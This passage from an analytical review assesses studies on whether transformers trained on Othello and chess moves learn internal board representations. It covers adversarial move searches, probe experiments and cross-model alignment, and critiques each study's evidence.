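The study nevertheless argues that networks with a stronger bias towards the board do better on these tasks. Its evidence is the correlation between accuracy and a ratio of the two scores. This ratio is higher for networks that treat equal boards alike and different boards differently. The paper reports correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. Much of this negative correlation is due to the untrained RNN, which has by far the highest ratio and some of the lowest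 accuracies. These correlations don't show that the inductive bias test predicts how well a network will handle new tasks about the board.

A poor score on the test is therefore evidence about what a network relies on when it has little information. It doesn't establish that the network has no representation of the board.

### Playing against the network's weak spots

Replacing moves at random might miss the positions where a network is weakest. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) searches for such positions in chess. An adversary plays legal moves as White and tries to get the network to reply with an illegal one. The test checks only the network's top choice, so it needs no probability threshold and doesn't require the network to predict every legal move.

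Researchers trained 24 transformers with 12 layers each, four on each of six collections of games: three sets of random games, and games from strong human players, from chess engines and from Lichess. The first of the four was trained on ordinary next-token prediction, and the second was trained to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. The other two repeated these methods but added a linear board probe, which was trained together with the network.

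The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which each of two networks with ordinary training failed. On held-out games, both made legal moves more than 99.8% of the time. Most test games began with ten moves from the training data. In the last column, the Lichess network started after 60 random legal moves instead, counting each player's turn as one move.

| How White chooses among legal moves | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
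|---|---|---|---|
| The move the network considers most likely | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |
| At random | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| The move the network considers least likely | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
| The move that most increases the board probe's error | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
| The move that makes some illegal reply most likely | 97.2 | about 39 | 86.4 |

The strongest adversary defeated nearly all the networks in most of their games. The Lichess network held up best from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to its tendency to return to common lines, and the results from random starting positions support that explanation. The network trained on random Othello games was almost unaffected by an adversary that played the least likely moves, but that adversary was one of the weaker ones in chess, where the differences between adversaries were large. Searching for moves that provoke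 an illegal reply would be a much harder test of the Othello network's coherence.

A network also failed if it wrongly predicted that the game was over. Against the strongest adversary, this error ended 50.2% of the random-games network's games, while illegal moves ended 44.5%. When White followed the Lichess network's predictions, false endings were more common than illegal moves (21.2% against 3.0%). About 70% of the Lichess games had ended early, mostly because someone resigned or the players agreed a draw, so predicting an early end may be a good guess about human behaviour.

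Networks trained to predict all legal moves lasted longer. Against the strongest adversary, the version trained on 10 million random games survived an average of 81 moves, compared with 52 for the version with ordinary training. But these networks tended to break down once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board. A simpler explanation is that the GPT-2 design learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never provides useful vectors for places it doesn't reach. This would disrupt even a network that had tracked the board perfectly up to that point.

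A network can make an illegal move even when it has the right board. If it tries to move a piece from an empty square, it has probably misplaced the piece. But the most common errors included moving a piece that was blocked or couldn't answer a check, and mistakes such as invalid castling. A network could make these by applying the rules badly to the correct board.

### What the chess study says about board probes

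The networks trained together with a probe are the clearest case of passing the probes and still getting the game wrong. For 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost exactly 100%, but the strongest adversary still beat the network in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% before. This is partly because joint training makes the board one of the network's outputs, so the network can learn to produce the board in its last layer without using it to choose moves.

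Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. They give three main reasons:

- The adversary that tried to mislead the probe did increase its errors, but it rarely did better than random moves at making the network fail.
- When that adversary did succeed, the illegal move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. For the random-games network with ordinary training, only 14.4% of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reported.
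- The change to the last layer that would most improve the probe's answer is almost at right angles to the one that would most improve the predicted move.

All their probes read the last layer, which considerably weakens this conclusion. By then a network has nearly finished computing the next move, so the encoded board may have influenced that move several layers earlier. In Karvonen's 8-layer chess network, editing the encoded board changed the predicted moves in the middle layers but had almost no effect in the last, so testing only that layer would have missed the board's causal role in that network too.

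The adversary that targets the probe is also an indirect test, because it changes the moves rather than the activations. An unusual position may confuse a probe trained on ordinary games without disrupting the network's own computation. Balogh and Jelasity do establish, more narrowly, that a probe on the last layer is a poor guide to whether the next move will be legal, and that training a network to report the board doesn't make it follow the rules.

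### Comparing networks with each other

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuan and Søgaard, reaches a much more favourable conclusion. They wanted evidence that doesn't depend on probes, so they compared their seven kinds of language model in pairs, using methods developed for matching word vectors across languages.

For each pair, they gave both networks the same games and learned a linear map $W$ that brings the final-layer activations $F_1$ of one network as close as possible to the activations $F_2$ of the other:

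$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert WF_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

The supervised version is given pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version learns a map that makes the two sets of activations indistinguishable to another network, then refines it. The average cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 69.2% to 93.1% with supervision and from 72.6% to 97.2% without. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the networks converge on a shared representation of the game, and that this is stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

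The method avoids one weakness of probing, because it gives neither the networks nor the map any information about what a board looks like. But for the same reason, the score doesn't measure whether the shared structure is a board. Both networks receive the same moves and learn to predict the same thing, so their last layers could resemble each other because both encode the latest move, the stage of the game and the likely next moves. The study's headline accuracy of up to 99% doesn't show that the shared structure is a board, because the alignment scores measure similarity between networks, not the share of squares that a network gets right.

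The networks they compared also played badly. For this experiment, Yuan and Søgaard used versions trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, the BART and Mistral versions chose an illegal move 31.7% and 34.4% of the time, yet this pair had the highest similarity of all, 97.2%. After training on the full set of random games, both had error rates below 0.1%. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that either network has learned the game.

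That score is also odd because the same pair reached only 79.1% with supervision, which gave the method more information about which activations belonged together. This suggests that the score partly reflects something other than matching the right positions, such as a direction that all of a network's activations share. Comparing untrained networks in the same way would help show how much of the similarity has nothing to do with Othello, but the alignment results include no such baseline.

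Yuan and Søgaard also examined the networks' vectors for individual squares. In examples from the two best networks, the vector closest to that of the predicted move belonged to a neighbouring square. This is more direct evidence of spatial structure, but neighbouring squares also tend to become playable at similar times, so a network could produce this pattern without tracking which discs are on the squares.

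Their study therefore supports the claim that different architectures learn similar features from Othello moves, but not the stronger claim that those features represent the board. To test that, one could train a board probe on one network and use the learned map to apply it to another. One could also check whether the move orders C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 end up closer together than move orders that lead to different boards.
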